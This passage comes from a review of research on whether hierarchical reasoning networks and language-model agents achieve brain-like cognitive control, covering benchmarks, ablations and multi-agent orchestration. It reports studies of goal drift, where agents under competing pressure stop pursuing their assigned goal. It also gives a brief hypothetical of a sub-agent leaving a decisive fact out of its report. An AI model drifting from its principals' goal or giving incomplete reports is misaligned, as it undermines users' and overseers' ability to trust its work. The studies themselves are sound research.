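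In *Mimir*, Schneider-Kamp, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) take TRM to show that the hierarchy isn't needed, but TRM removed only part of it. TRM uses one network in place of two separate modules, but it still has two states, one of which changes more slowly than the other. TRM also changed the training. HRM uses a shortcut that corrects only the last update of each module, while TRM corrects every update in the final cycle, so TRM's higher score doesn't by itself show that separate modules hurt performance. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) points out that TRM still relies heavily on altered copies of the puzzles, repeated correction during training, and combining many predictions at test time.

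In its own ablations, TRM even did better with two states than with one or several. With two, it solved 87.4 percent of Sudoku-Extreme, a set of very hard puzzles. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) reports that a single-state version scored 15.5 points lower, or about 72 percent. *Nested Shared-Operator Recursion on ARC-AGI-1* (Neri, Gaeta and colleagues, 2026) cites a score of 77.6 percent for a version with several working states.

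In September 2026, Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, compared HRM with four simpler networks on 500 Sudoku-Extreme puzzles. The four had 25 to 28 million parameters, and this is how many puzzles each solved at its best:

| Network | Revises its answer? | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent transformer with one state | Yes | 51.4% |
| Universal transformer, a variant that shares more of its parameters | Yes | 48.4% |
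| Ordinary transformer | No | 0.4% |
| GRU, an older recurrent network that reads the grid once | No | 0% |

The recurrent transformer slightly outperformed HRM while using eight layers per round, compared with the equivalent of 24 in HRM (four fast updates and two slow ones, with four layers each). The GRU failed even though it is recurrent in the usual sense. Returning to the same draft helped on Sudoku, and the GRU doesn't do that because it only carries information from one square to the next.

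The narrow win means little. Rodrigues and Kang tested several saved versions of each simple network on the same 500 puzzles and reported the best. The recurrent transformer's next saved version solved only 32.6 percent. For HRM, they used the version its developers had released. It is fair to conclude that one state can do about as well as HRM's two, but not that it does better.

This doesn't necessarily conflict with TRM's ablation. Even TRM's single-state version seems to have done much better than anything in Rodrigues and Kang's table, although the test puzzles and training differed. A second state may help a well-trained network without being the reason HRM did well.

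### What the two states contain

If the slow module plans and the fast module carries out the plan, damaging each should cause a different kind of failure, and the pattern should be similar across tasks. Rodrigues and Kang tested this by changing the states as the released version of HRM ran. In one experiment, they replaced a state with the corresponding state from a different puzzle.

On Sudoku, the network stored its solution in the slow state. Replacing the slow state with one from another puzzle cut the share of correct squares by 61 percentage points when done partway through and by 67 when done in the last round, and it shifted the answer towards the other puzzle's solution. Swapping the fast state had almost no effect. Freezing the slow state from early on reduced accuracy by 9 points, while freezing the fast state did not reduce it.

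The results were different for mazes. From the fifth round on, swapping the fast state reduced the share of valid paths by 43 to 56 percentage points. Swapping the slow state had little effect until the last round, when the network uses that state to produce its answer. The fast state therefore seems to have held the route for most of the run. HRM also found most routes quickly, with valid paths rising from 25 percent after the first round to 89 percent after the second.

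So the two states have different roles, but training determines those roles for each task. Calling the slow state a plan is also misleading for Sudoku, where it works more like a partly solved grid. TRM uses its two states in a similar way, one for a draft answer and the other for the working behind it.

There was little sign that the slow state was more abstract than the fast one. Rodrigues and Kang trained simple classifiers to detect, from each state, whether a digit broke Sudoku's rule against repeats in a row. The classifiers were right 88 percent of the time with either state. Deleting the direction in the network's activity that a classifier relied on harmed performance no more than deleting a random direction, so HRM may not use the information in that form. In Kobayashi and colleagues' study, by contrast, changing activity that represented a subgoal changed where the agent went.

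### A stronger result in language

In May 2026, HRM's developers presented HRM-Text, a language model with a billion parameters that uses two slow cycles of three fast updates each (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *HRM-Text*). They compared it with other designs at roughly equal training computation, which addresses the main weakness of the ARC Prize comparison. The scores below are from DROP, a test of questions about a passage that often require counting or arithmetic.

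| Model | DROP score | Main difference from HRM-Text |
|---|---|---|
| HRM-Text, 1 billion parameters | 82.2 | |
| Looped transformer, 1 billion | 76.2 | Repeats its layers without two levels |
| RINS, 1 billion | 79.9 | Another way of repeating layers |
| Ordinary transformer, 1 billion | 75.3 | No repetition, but nearly three times as much training text |
| Deep ordinary transformer, 3 billion | 77.0 | No repetition, but three times the parameters |
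| Wide ordinary transformer, 3 billion | 74.0 | The same, with larger layers instead of more of them |

The looped transformer is the most useful comparison because it matched HRM-Text in number of parameters, amount of training text, computation and amount of repetition. HRM-Text still beat it by 6 points, which is the best evidence so far that the two-level structure does something that repetition alone doesn't.

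The comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of the two-level structure. HRM-Text has its own method of keeping its states stable, and its training gradually extends how far back each correction reaches. The developers present both as features that distinguish it from generic looped transformers, so some of the 6 points could come from these features. The table also gives one training run per model, and the developers had more reason to optimize their own design than its rivals.

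One of two checks suggested that HRM-Text's DROP score had benefited from seeing some of the questions during training. Any gain was small, because the model scored 81.1 on questions that didn't overlap with its training data.

The gap between HRM-Text and the ordinary billion-parameter transformer is more consistent. HRM-Text scored higher in 23 of 24 comparisons across eight tests and three training methods. It scored 60.7 to the transformer's 53.2 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and 84.5 to 75.1 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. These comparisons measure the combined effect of repetition and two levels.

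Training methods mattered at least as much as the two-level architecture. Changing what the ordinary transformer learned to predict, and letting it read the whole question at once, raised its MMLU score from 40.6 to 53.2. Adding the two-level architecture raised it by another 7.6 points. These results should temper the developers' claim that HRM-Text competes with models trained using 96 to 432 times as much computation. Those models also had very different training data. HRM-Text learned only from questions or instructions with their answers, many of them multiple-choice, and it scored zero when Schneider-Kamp and colleagues tested it on writing computer programs.

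The developers also built versions of TRM for language. HRM-Text divides its parameters between two modules, so each update uses half of them. TRM puts all of its parameters in one module, so each update takes twice the computation. When a billion-parameter TRM used fewer updates to offset this, its training was unstable and it scored 67.6 on GSM8K, compared with 84.5 for HRM-Text. With 0.6 billion parameters and the full number of updates, TRM scored 78.5, almost the same as an HRM-Text of that size (78.4), but used about twice the computation. Separate modules therefore saved computation in these language models, although a single small module had been enough to beat HRM on ARC puzzles.

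A separate experiment found a much larger advantage for two speeds, but it is less convincing. Han (2026), in *Hierarchical vs. Flat Iteration in Shared-Weight Transformers*, trained language models with about 1.2 billion parameters and measured their error in predicting text. The two-speed model had an error of 4.18, compared with about 7.6 for a model that repeated one block. An error of 4.18 is roughly equivalent to guessing among 65 equally likely words, and 7.6 to guessing among 2,000.

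That gap is too big to be a normal difference between working designs. Looped transformers trained well in the HRM-Text experiments, so Han's looped transformer probably failed to train properly. The two-speed model also had learned gates that limited how much its states changed at each step, which might have prevented the same failure. With standard settings, Han's two-speed model did slightly worse than an ordinary four-layer transformer.

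### Changing the schedule after training

Mimir, a Danish and English language model from August 2026, uses the HRM-Text design with 1.78 billion parameters and more varied training data. Its later version had a higher average score than every other model under 2 billion parameters that Schneider-Kamp and colleagues tested. They didn't train a matched model without the two levels, so Mimir's scores don't show that the levels helped.

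Their more relevant experiment changed how often each module ran after training was over. Mimir had trained with two slow cycles of three fast updates. These are its GSM8K scores with other schedules:

| Slow cycles | Fast updates per cycle | Total updates | GSM8K score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 46.6 |
| 2 | 3 (as trained) | 8 | 86.7 |
| 2 | 5 | 12 | 84.4 |
| 3 | 3 | 12 | 0.5 |

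Mimir's accuracy held up with extra fast updates and fell gradually with fewer, but adding or removing one slow cycle ruined it. The total amount of computation can't explain this, because schedules with the same total gave very different results. The two modules had clearly come to do different jobs.

With three slow cycles, Mimir lost only about 7 points on average on multiple-choice tests, but on 99 percent of the mathematics problems it gave no answer the researchers could read. This looks more like a breakdown in producing text than a loss of planning. Schneider-Kamp and colleagues also caution that although Mimir had adapted to two slow cycles, it did not necessarily need two. A model trained with three might work well.

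### Would a third level help?

If a slow level is useful, an intermediate level might be too. Neri and colleagues tested this in October 2026 by adding an intermediate state to HRM, TRM and the Universal Reasoning Model (URM), which repeatedly updates a single state. The intermediate state changed once for every two changes in the fast state and added no parameters to the network.

The extra level brought no consistent benefit. These are the percentages of individual items, mostly grid squares, that each version got right on ARC-AGI-1:

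| Model | Original | With the extra level |
|---|---|---|
| HRM, first run | 60.6 | 60.3 |
| HRM, second run | 58.1 | 42.4 |
| TRM | 59.9 | 58.6 |
| URM, longer training | 62.8 | 62.8 |

Getting 60 percent of a grid right is far from solving it. Almost none of the models solved any puzzles outright, because the researchers had a single GPU and trained for much less time than the original developers. We can't learn much about what helps networks solve the puzzles from networks that have barely begun to solve them. The extra level also changed how often the puzzle was fed into the calculation and, in HRM, greatly increased the amount of computation. Neri and colleagues reasonably leave open whether the results were due to the hierarchy.

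They also list the published ARC-AGI-1 scores of the three models as 40.3 percent for HRM, 44.6 for TRM and 53.8 for URM. URM, which has no slow level, scored highest, although each team used its own training and testing methods. URM's score is for a single attempt, and the others are for two. The scores are useful for comparing small puzzle-solving networks, but they don't measure the current limits of AI. The large language models that HRM beat date from the first half of 2025.

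### Three ingredients, three verdicts

Repeatedly revising an answer, a form of recurrence, clearly helps on puzzles. Networks that revised their answers solved about half of the hard Sudoku puzzles, while similar networks without revision solved almost none. ARC Prize also found a large effect on a different test. In language, the benefit is less certain when the models compared use equal computation. The looped transformer scored slightly higher on DROP than an ordinary transformer of the same size, but slightly lower than the deep one with three times the parameters.

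The evidence for two timescales is mixed. HRM-Text's lead over the looped transformer and TRM's loss of 15.5 points with a single state both support them. But neither experiment changed only the timescale, because removing the slow level also removes a state. A better test would keep two states and two modules, and compare updating both equally often with updating the slow module every third step, at the same total computation. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* describes a network with a single learned state that keeps running averages of that state over several timescales and takes its answer only from the slow averages. If designs like that work well, a machine could benefit from slowly changing information without having a slow module.

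The evidence is weakest for separate modules. HRM did about as well without its slow module, and TRM did better than HRM with one shared network, though its training was also better. HRM-Text is the exception, but its advantages over TRM were largely stability and lower compute use. Those could still be good reasons to build a large model with separate modules.

### How much like the frontal cortex is it?

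HRM's developers offer one direct comparison with the brain. They measured how many independent directions the activity in each module varied along, using the participation ratio:

participation ratio = (sum of the variances)² ÷ (sum of the squared variances)

If activity has a variance of 1 along each of four directions, the ratio is 4² ÷ 4, or 4. If the variances are 9, 1, 1 and 1, the ratio is 12² ÷ 84, or about 1.7, because one direction dominates. After training on Sudoku, the ratio was 90 for the slow module and 30 for the fast one. In an untrained copy, both ratios were close to 41. In the mouse cortex, activity also varies along more directions in higher areas than in lower ones, by a factor of about 2.25, compared with 3 in HRM.

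The untrained copy is a good control and shows that the difference comes from learning. But Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is correlational, and Rodrigues and Kang's results suggest a simpler explanation. On Sudoku, the slow state contains the developing solution, which differs in many ways from puzzle to puzzle. Repeating the measurement on mazes, where the route is mostly in the fast state, would help test this explanation. The mouse comparison also runs from sensory to association areas, so it has little to do with the order of areas within the human frontal cortex.

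The resemblance to frontal control is weaker still. HRM's slow state changes on a fixed schedule, whereas in O'Reilly and Frank's theory a gate opens only when there is something worth storing. A kitchen robot built like HRM couldn't revise its slow state the moment the carafe cracked, and might revise it a second later for no reason. HRM combines its states simply by adding them, and its developers left gating for future work.

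The slow module also doesn't select the rule, because the input already indicates it. Each version of an ARC task, including rotated and recoloured ones, has an identifying code, and HRM learns a set of numbers for each code that indicates which transformation to apply. The network receives these numbers with the new grid, but never receives the task's worked examples alongside it. In cognitive control terms, the code is a cue and the learned numbers serve as a task set. HRM therefore can't attempt a puzzle whose code was missing from its training. It also works on one puzzle at a time and resets its states before the next, so it never has to protect a goal from distraction, set one aside for later, or detect a change of rule.

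## How well do language models hold and switch goals without an added controller?

Unlike HRM, a language model can keep a goal as text in its input while it works on something else. Without a component designed for cognitive control, the best models of late 2026 complete about half of the software tasks that take skilled people a full day, and they solve unfamiliar games in fewer moves than people. Language models do worse when a strong habit or a lot of outdated information competes with the instruction, though most of that evidence comes from older or smaller models.

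### A goal kept as text

A language model's context is all the text it can use when it produces the next word, including the user's instructions, the model's own earlier output and the results of any tools. Unlike a goal in Miller and Cohen's theory, a goal in the context needs no sustained activity to preserve it, but it still has to influence the model's output at the right moment.

That depends on attention, the matching of queries to keys that Traylor and colleagues studied. The network gives each match a score and turns the scores into weights:

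weight of an item = e^(its score) ÷ the sum of e^(score) over all items

Suppose an agent is about to buy something, and "spend at most $60" scores 3 while a café's opening hours score 1. The budget then gets 88 percent of the weight and the opening hours 12 percent. A real transformer calculates many such sets of weights in every layer. Training determines the scores and what the network does with the information it retrieves. Developers first train the network to predict text, then reward it for following instructions and, in recent models, for finishing long tasks. Without the later training, a model might respond to "Order coffee for 12 people" by writing the next item on a to-do list.

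Here is how an agent could pursue a subgoal, deal with an interruption and return:

1. The user asks the agent to order coffee for 12 people on Friday and spend at most $60. The model writes a plan: compare cafés, check delivery times, place the order.
2. It starts on the first step by calling a search tool. The program around the model runs the search and adds the prices at one café to the context.
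3. The user interrupts to ask which room the meeting is in. The model looks in the calendar and answers.
4. The context now contains an answered question and an unfinished comparison. The most likely continuation is to look up the next café, so the model does that.

The surrounding program, often called a harness or scaffold, runs the tools but doesn't choose the goals. No separate component stored "compare cafés" and reactivated it after the interruption. Returning to that goal depends on the plan still being in the context and on the model attending to it. When the context fills up, many agents replace older text with a summary. If the summary leaves out the $60 limit, the agent may spend $80 even though every later step looks sensible.

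Most language models process each word using the words before it but not the words after it. An instruction in the first line can therefore affect how the model processes all the later text, without the later text affecting how the model processes the instruction. This asymmetry comes from the order of the text, so a stray remark in the first line has the same advantage as a goal placed there, and training has to teach the model which of the two to follow.

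### Following an instruction against a habit

Like people, language models have had far more practice reading words than naming colours, so the Stroop test suits them well. Suketu Patel, Hongbin Wang and Jin Fan gave it to two models from 2024, using pictures of word lists. According to the PNAS Nexus press release *AI fails classic attention test*, GPT-4o named the conflicting ink colours correctly 91 percent of the time with five words, 57 percent with ten and 15 percent with forty. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy held steady up to twenty words but fell to 24 percent with forty. The students Stroop tested stayed accurate on lists of 100.

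*Advanced AI models suffer a near-total collapse on classic psychology test* (Dolan, 2026) reports that models named colours with nearly perfect accuracy when rows of X's replaced the words, so they could distinguish the colours. They could also interpret the instruction, since they followed it on short lists of words. On longer lists, they reverted to reading the words instead of naming their colours.

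Patel attributes the failure to the lack of a mechanism for top-down control. He thinks attention can make reading the words less likely but can't firmly suppress it. The researchers found similar results with GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5, all more than a year old by December 2026. But Digital Today reports that GPT-5 solved the test almost perfectly when it wrote and ran code. Patel considers this cheating, like a person blurring their vision so that they can't read the words. His objection is fair if the question is whether the network can suppress a habit, but an agent that has to sort a thousand labels by colour should use the code.

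Larger models do much better when they see one item at a time. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 54 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on text versions of 13 psychological tasks. In the Stroop test, a written label gave the colour of each word. When the word and its colour conflicted, the models' average accuracy fell from 92.6 to 55.5 percent, compared with a fall from 97.6 to 92.5 percent in people. But among the nine models with at least 27 billion parameters, the drop was only about 4 percentage points larger than in people, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The same nine models never pressed after a "don't press" signal, whereas people, who were under time pressure, pressed 21 percent of the time.

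Some errors may also come from ambiguous questions. "What color is the word in this image?" could refer to the ink or to the colour the word names. *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* (2026) found that the wording of the question changed how much the word interfered in one model, although some interference remained with both wordings.

### Information that never goes away

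In O'Reilly and Frank's theory, opening a gate replaces an old item in working memory with a new one, whereas a transformer's context keeps both. If a patient's blood pressure reads 120, then 128, then 125, all three numbers stay in the text, and the model has to give more weight to the latest.

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, tested how well language models replace old information with new. They gave each model a stream of updates to 46 categories, with 3 to 400 updates per category, and then asked for the latest value in each. Accuracy fell steadily as the number of updates multiplied, and the wrong answers were mostly outdated values. Accuracy still fell when the input length was held constant, so longer text wasn't the only cause. Telling the models to forget the earlier values barely helped.

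The attention formula suggests why outdated values interfere more as they accumulate. If the current value scores 3 and each outdated value scores 1, the current value gets 42 percent of the weight against 10 outdated values but only 7 percent against 100. This is a simplification, and a network that has learned to give the current value a score of 8 would still put 92 percent of the weight on it against 100 outdated values. Something like this may explain why larger models resisted interference better, while maximum context length made no significant difference.

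Wang and Sun contrast the models' decline with earlier experiments in which people's recall got worse at first and then levelled off. They didn't give people the same test, and the comparison is unfair at the upper end, where a person would have to follow 18,400 updates (400 to each of 46 categories) without notes. The models also responded poorly to an instruction to forget, which is a clearer difference because such instructions help people.

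The n-back task tests updating on a smaller scale. In the 2-back version, people see a series of letters and indicate whether each one matches the letter two places earlier. Hou and colleagues left all the letters visible to the models, which removes most of the memory problem. The models still wrongly reported a match on 33 percent of ordinary non-matching letters, compared with 7 percent for people. Seven of the nine largest models still made this error more often than people did.

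Among the models that could tell matches from non-matches, only the three that write out their reasoning before answering reached 80 percent accuracy, averaged over the two kinds of letter. The biggest of these had 14 billion parameters. Much larger models that answered at once did worse. Writing down intermediate steps seems to help with this kind of updating more than size does. But Hou and colleagues didn't test closed models such as GPT or Claude, so the results don't show how the best systems would do.

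### Switching when nobody announces the change

*Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025) found that language models were much less accurate than people on a text version of the card-sorting test, in which the rule changes without warning, and that their accuracy fell as the conversation got longer. *Visual Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Level Cognitive Flexibility* (2025) reported that GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched or beat people, provided that the cards were described in text and the models wrote out their reasoning. The studies used different set-ups, but the second is strong evidence that transformers can switch rules.

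*Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) adapted the idea to agents that choose among tools. The agents scheduled meetings using three groups of tools that did the same job, but only one group was reliable at a time. Each agent worked for 90 turns in the Hermes Agent harness, and the reliable group could change after turns 15, 40 and 65. The tools' descriptions stayed the same, so an agent could discover a change only when calls failed.

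Ye measures set-shifting accuracy by multiplying together the shares of calls that go to the reliable group after each possible change. An agent that sends half of its calls to the reliable group after each of two changes scores 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25.

| Model | Turns completed after a change to a new group | Set-shifting accuracy | Accuracy with an added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 87% | 0.14 | 0.86 |
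| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 66% | 0.38 | 0.74 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 60% | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 39% | 0.25 | 0.32 |

GPT-5.5 completed most of the work without really switching between tool groups, because it kept calling several at once and one of them usually worked. The less capable models more often settled into a routine that left out the reliable group. Ye then added an instruction to reuse whichever tool had worked most recently and to change groups after a failure. With this instruction, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro switched well, so they already had the ability but hadn't adopted the strategy on their own. The other two models hardly changed. Ye did not test people for comparison, and calling several tools is a reasonable precaution when extra calls use few resources.

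### Unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3 puts an agent into small turn-based games without instructions. The agent has to find out what its actions do, work out what counts as winning, and plan how to get there. People can solve every game. Chollet (2026), who created the ARC tests, reported that the best AI systems scored below 1 percent in March 2026.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 percent and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18 percent. The organisation examined 160 replays along with the models' reasoning. In some replays, a model abandoned a correct idea about the game, and in others it persisted with a wrong one.

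GPT-6 Astra had overcome nearly all of this by the autumn. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's internal reasoning state between requests and condenses long conversations.

| Reasoning effort | Notes only | Reasoning state preserved |
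|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra solved almost everything when its reasoning state was preserved, however much effort it put into reasoning. Its best score with notes alone was 62.7 percent, and the run cost more. The network was the same in both cases, so much of the difference must come from what it could remember. Choosing what to write down resembles the job of an input gate, and Astra did much worse when it had to rely on those choices. Notes alone were still enough for most of the test. Astra used a shorthand it had made up to record the state of the game and lists of steps in order.

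ARC Prize had also tested about 500 members of the public. Astra, at maximum effort and with its reasoning preserved, needed fewer actions than the median successful player on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. Astra could also write and run code in a third harness, PRO-LONG, where it built its own maze solvers and planners. ARC Prize notes that the people had no such tools, so the PRO-LONG results measure the model and its tools together.

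Astra's score on these games shows that an AI system can find a goal in an unfamiliar setting, keep to it and revise its ideas without a harness that manages its subgoals. However, the games have fixed rules and a definite way to win, and ARC Prize doesn't regard the score as proof of general intelligence.

### Long work, and losing the goal

METR, which measures what AI systems can do, describes models by their time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with 50% success, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. METR runs the models in a harness that lets them use tools. The best public model had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the longest horizon at 27 hours on a new, harder set of mostly software tasks with checkable answers, and found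 that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

A 27-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take a person. A model may finish them much sooner, so the figure doesn't mean that it stays focused for 27 hours. But a model that regularly lost track of the goal probably couldn't complete such tasks, because each one requires a long series of steps toward the same end.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent under different assumptions. But a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, which would put the 27-hour horizon anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

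The kind of task matters more. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that its tasks are self-contained and clearly specified, whereas most real work depends on earlier conversations and familiarity with a project. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times as long as those based on the companies' data.

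The November update also included tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff didn't consider any of the model-designed AI evaluations useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A model can fail at these tasks while still remembering its goal, so the failures are better evidence of limited judgement than of difficulty holding a goal.

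In 2025, Rauno Arike and colleagues directly tested goal drift, in which an agent gradually stops pursuing its assigned goal. They gave agents a goal in a simulated trading job and then exposed them to pressure towards competing goals. The best agent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with added scaffolding, kept to its goal almost perfectly through more than 100,000 tokens (pieces of text slightly shorter than a word) in the hardest setting, but every model drifted to some degree. As the context grew, the models became more likely to continue whatever pattern it contained, and drift increased with that tendency.

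Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson had agents run a simulated vending machine business in the same year. Every model had some runs in which it forgot orders, misread delivery schedules or got caught up in an irrelevant problem, and it rarely recovered. These breakdowns weren't clearly related to when the context filled up. This fits Wang and Sun's results and suggests that a goal can lose its influence while the words expressing it are still in the context. The METR results imply that newer models hold goals much better, but we can't tell from a success rate how many of the remaining failures are due to drift.

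### Has training built a controller?

The open-weight transformers described above have no built-in goal store or upper level, and their layers have much the same structure from bottom to top. OpenAI keeps Astra's design private, so its results are weaker evidence of how models perform without an added controller. Training may still have produced something that functions as a controller in any of these models, as it did in the small network where Traylor and colleagues found gates.

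Language models do some of this control through written plans and notes, but they can now do a good deal without writing anything down. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* measured how well Astra answers without written reasoning. The result was in line with a UK government estimate that it can solve mathematics problems that take people about 30 minutes. The same researchers had expected models to pass 7 minutes by 2028. To find out what happens inside a network during such work, researchers have to change its activity and observe the effects.

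In 2023, Roee Hendel, Mor Geva and Amir Globerson showed that a language model can compress a task into a single pattern of activity. They gave models a few examples of a rule, such as "apple → red, lime → green", and copied one middle layer's activity at the last arrow. They inserted this pattern while the model processed a new item without examples. The model still applied the rule, with 80 to 90 percent of the accuracy it had when given examples. When the prompt contained examples of one rule and they inserted the pattern for another, the model mostly followed the inserted one. The pattern works much like a task set, although these were simple, one-step tasks.

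*Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested 13 models for an effect seen in people, who do better on a conflicting Stroop item if the previous item was also conflicting. Twelve of the models showed it. In one model, InternVL 3.5 with 4 billion parameters, the researchers found a group of features in the later layers that responded to conflict. Removing this group caused more errors on conflicting items but made little difference on matching ones. Reading and colour naming in general didn't depend on it, so it seems to help specifically when the word and colour disagree. It is unknown whether larger models have anything similar.

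The best evidence that language models plan comes from rhymes. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" were active before the model began the second line, and the line it wrote led up to that word. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. When they inserted "green", it wrote a different line ending in "green". The planned word persisted longer than the words leading up to it and influenced the choice of those words, which are two of the three properties of a control hierarchy. It lacked the third, abstraction, because "rabbit" is as concrete as any other word in the line.

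## Do planners and supervisors added around a model improve agents?

Language models can now keep to a goal through long tasks without a separate controller, but many developers still add one. Some split a model into roles named after parts of the brain, some put one agent in charge of others, and some place a slow planner above the fast network that moves a robot. These additions help most when they catch errors that the model would otherwise act on, when a task splits into independent parts, or when the main model is too slow to control a moving arm. On other tasks they can halve an agent's success rate. Neuroscience has contributed less to the successes than the names suggest.

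### One model in six roles

When language models in 2023 planned a route through a set of rooms, they often used doors that didn't exist, although they could tell that the same moves were impossible when asked about them separately. To address this, Mondal, Webb and Momennejad (2023), in *Improving Planning with Large Language Models*, built the Modular Agentic Planner (MAP), which assigns jobs such as proposing and checking moves to separate copies of GPT-4, each with its own instructions and at most a few examples. Momennejad reports in *A brain-inspired agentic architecture to improve planning with LLMs* that a version of the work appeared in *Nature Communications* in 2025.

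One of their tests was a text version of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks. The numbers 0, 1 and 2 start out in three lists, and the goal is to get them all into list C in order. A player may move only the last number in a list, and only to a list where every number is smaller. Suppose list A holds 0 and 1, list B holds 2, and list C is empty. MAP would work roughly like this:

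1. The Task Decomposer sets a subgoal that frees the 0, which is to get 1 and 2 into list B.
2. The Actor suggests two moves, such as 1 to B and 2 to C.
3. The Monitor checks both against the rules. It rejects the first because B contains a larger number, and it tells the Actor why. The Actor suggests moving 1 to C instead.
4. The Predictor works out what the lists would look like after each move. MAP repeats steps 2 to 4 to look one move further ahead.
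5. The Evaluator estimates how many moves would remain on each path, and MAP picks the most promising first move, here 2 to C.
6. The Orchestrator checks whether the lists match the subgoal. If they do, MAP turns to the final goal. If not, it goes back to step 2.

MAP did much better than GPT-4 alone on 24 such problems, at a high cost:

| Method | Problems solved | Calls to the model per problem |
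|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with two worked examples | 46% | 1 |
| GPT-4 with reasoning added to the examples | 42% | 1 |
| Tree of Thoughts, an earlier search method | 6% | 46 |
| MAP | 74% | 149 |
| MAP, reusing earlier outputs | 77% | 42 |

The full version of MAP processed about 135 times as much text per problem as GPT-4 did with two examples. Extra computation can't fully explain its success, because Tree of Thoughts made 46 calls, more than the lower-compute version of MAP, and solved almost nothing. But Tree of Thoughts is evidently a bad way to use those calls on this puzzle. A better control would let GPT-4 make about 40 attempts and have the Monitor discard the illegal ones. MAP's Decomposer also received a strategy that psychologists sometimes teach to people. When GPT-4 was given reasoning examples, adding the same strategy raised its score from 42 to 50 percent, so the strategy explains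 only part of the gap.

In ablation tests, MAP solved 50 percent of the problems with the Decomposer removed, 32 percent without the search and 27 percent without the Monitor. The last two scores are lower than GPT-4's score with two examples, so adding the planner without its Monitor was worse than adding no planner. MAP made no illegal moves with the Monitor, but 31 percent of its moves were illegal without it.

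Results on other tasks also suggest that the subgoals were not the main benefit. Mondal and colleagues switched off both the Decomposer and the search when they tested MAP on Mystery Blocksworld, a planning puzzle that gives objects and actions arbitrary names. MAP still solved 27.4 percent of problems, while the best alternative solved 10.6 percent. MAP did worse than GPT-4 with worked examples when the rewards in a set of rooms changed after the model had planned a route. It solved 48 percent of those problems on average, and GPT-4 solved 54 percent.

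Newer models probably gain much less from these modules. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before it answers, solved 52.8 percent of Mystery Blocksworld problems alone. This result isn't directly comparable with MAP's, since o1 is a different model and its reasoning also takes computation. Still, the Monitor's main function was to catch illegal moves, so it would add little to a model that rarely makes them. Mondal and colleagues tested MAP with GPT-4 and the smaller Llama 3 70B, so their results can't show that MAP would improve a model from late 2026.

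Mondal and colleagues compare the Monitor to the anterior cingulate cortex, the Predictor and Evaluator to the orbitofrontal cortex, and the Decomposer and Orchestrator to the front of the prefrontal cortex. The first comparison is loose because conflict monitoring depends on competition between responses, whereas the Monitor checks each move against written rules and would reject an illegal move even if no other move competed with it. They write that they needed the Monitor because language models break rules, and the Orchestrator to determine when MAP should stop. The other modules closely resemble parts of reinforcement learning systems and of the search programs of the 1950s.

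*Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026) uses MAP as an example of how a cognitive model can supply the design for an agent. MAP's researchers may well have chosen its modules this way. But the ablations test only whether checking helps, not whether it helps to check the way the brain does, so for now the brain regions are mostly names for engineering that works. The researchers could test the brain's method by replacing the Monitor with one that measures conflict between the Actor's suggestions.

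### One agent directing others

Many developers now use a lead agent, or orchestrator, that divides a request into parts and sends each part to a sub-agent as a message. Each sub-agent works in its own context, with its own tools, and sends back a report. The lead agent then combines the reports or asks for more work.

Suppose the request is to order coffee for a meeting on Friday. One sub-agent could compare prices while another checks delivery times, and neither has to read the other's search results. But the lead agent receives only their reports. If the first sub-agent finds that the cheapest café is closed on Fridays but leaves this out of its report, the lead agent may order from that café.

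Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, carried out the largest comparison of such teams with single agents. The researchers, from Google and MIT, tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, with the same tools and prompts for every design. These are average success rates on five of the sets:

| Task | Single agent | Team with a leader | Team that debates as equals |
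|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | 60.9% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 31.9% | 34.7% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 62.1% | 66.4% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 50.6% | 49.4% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | 33.2% |

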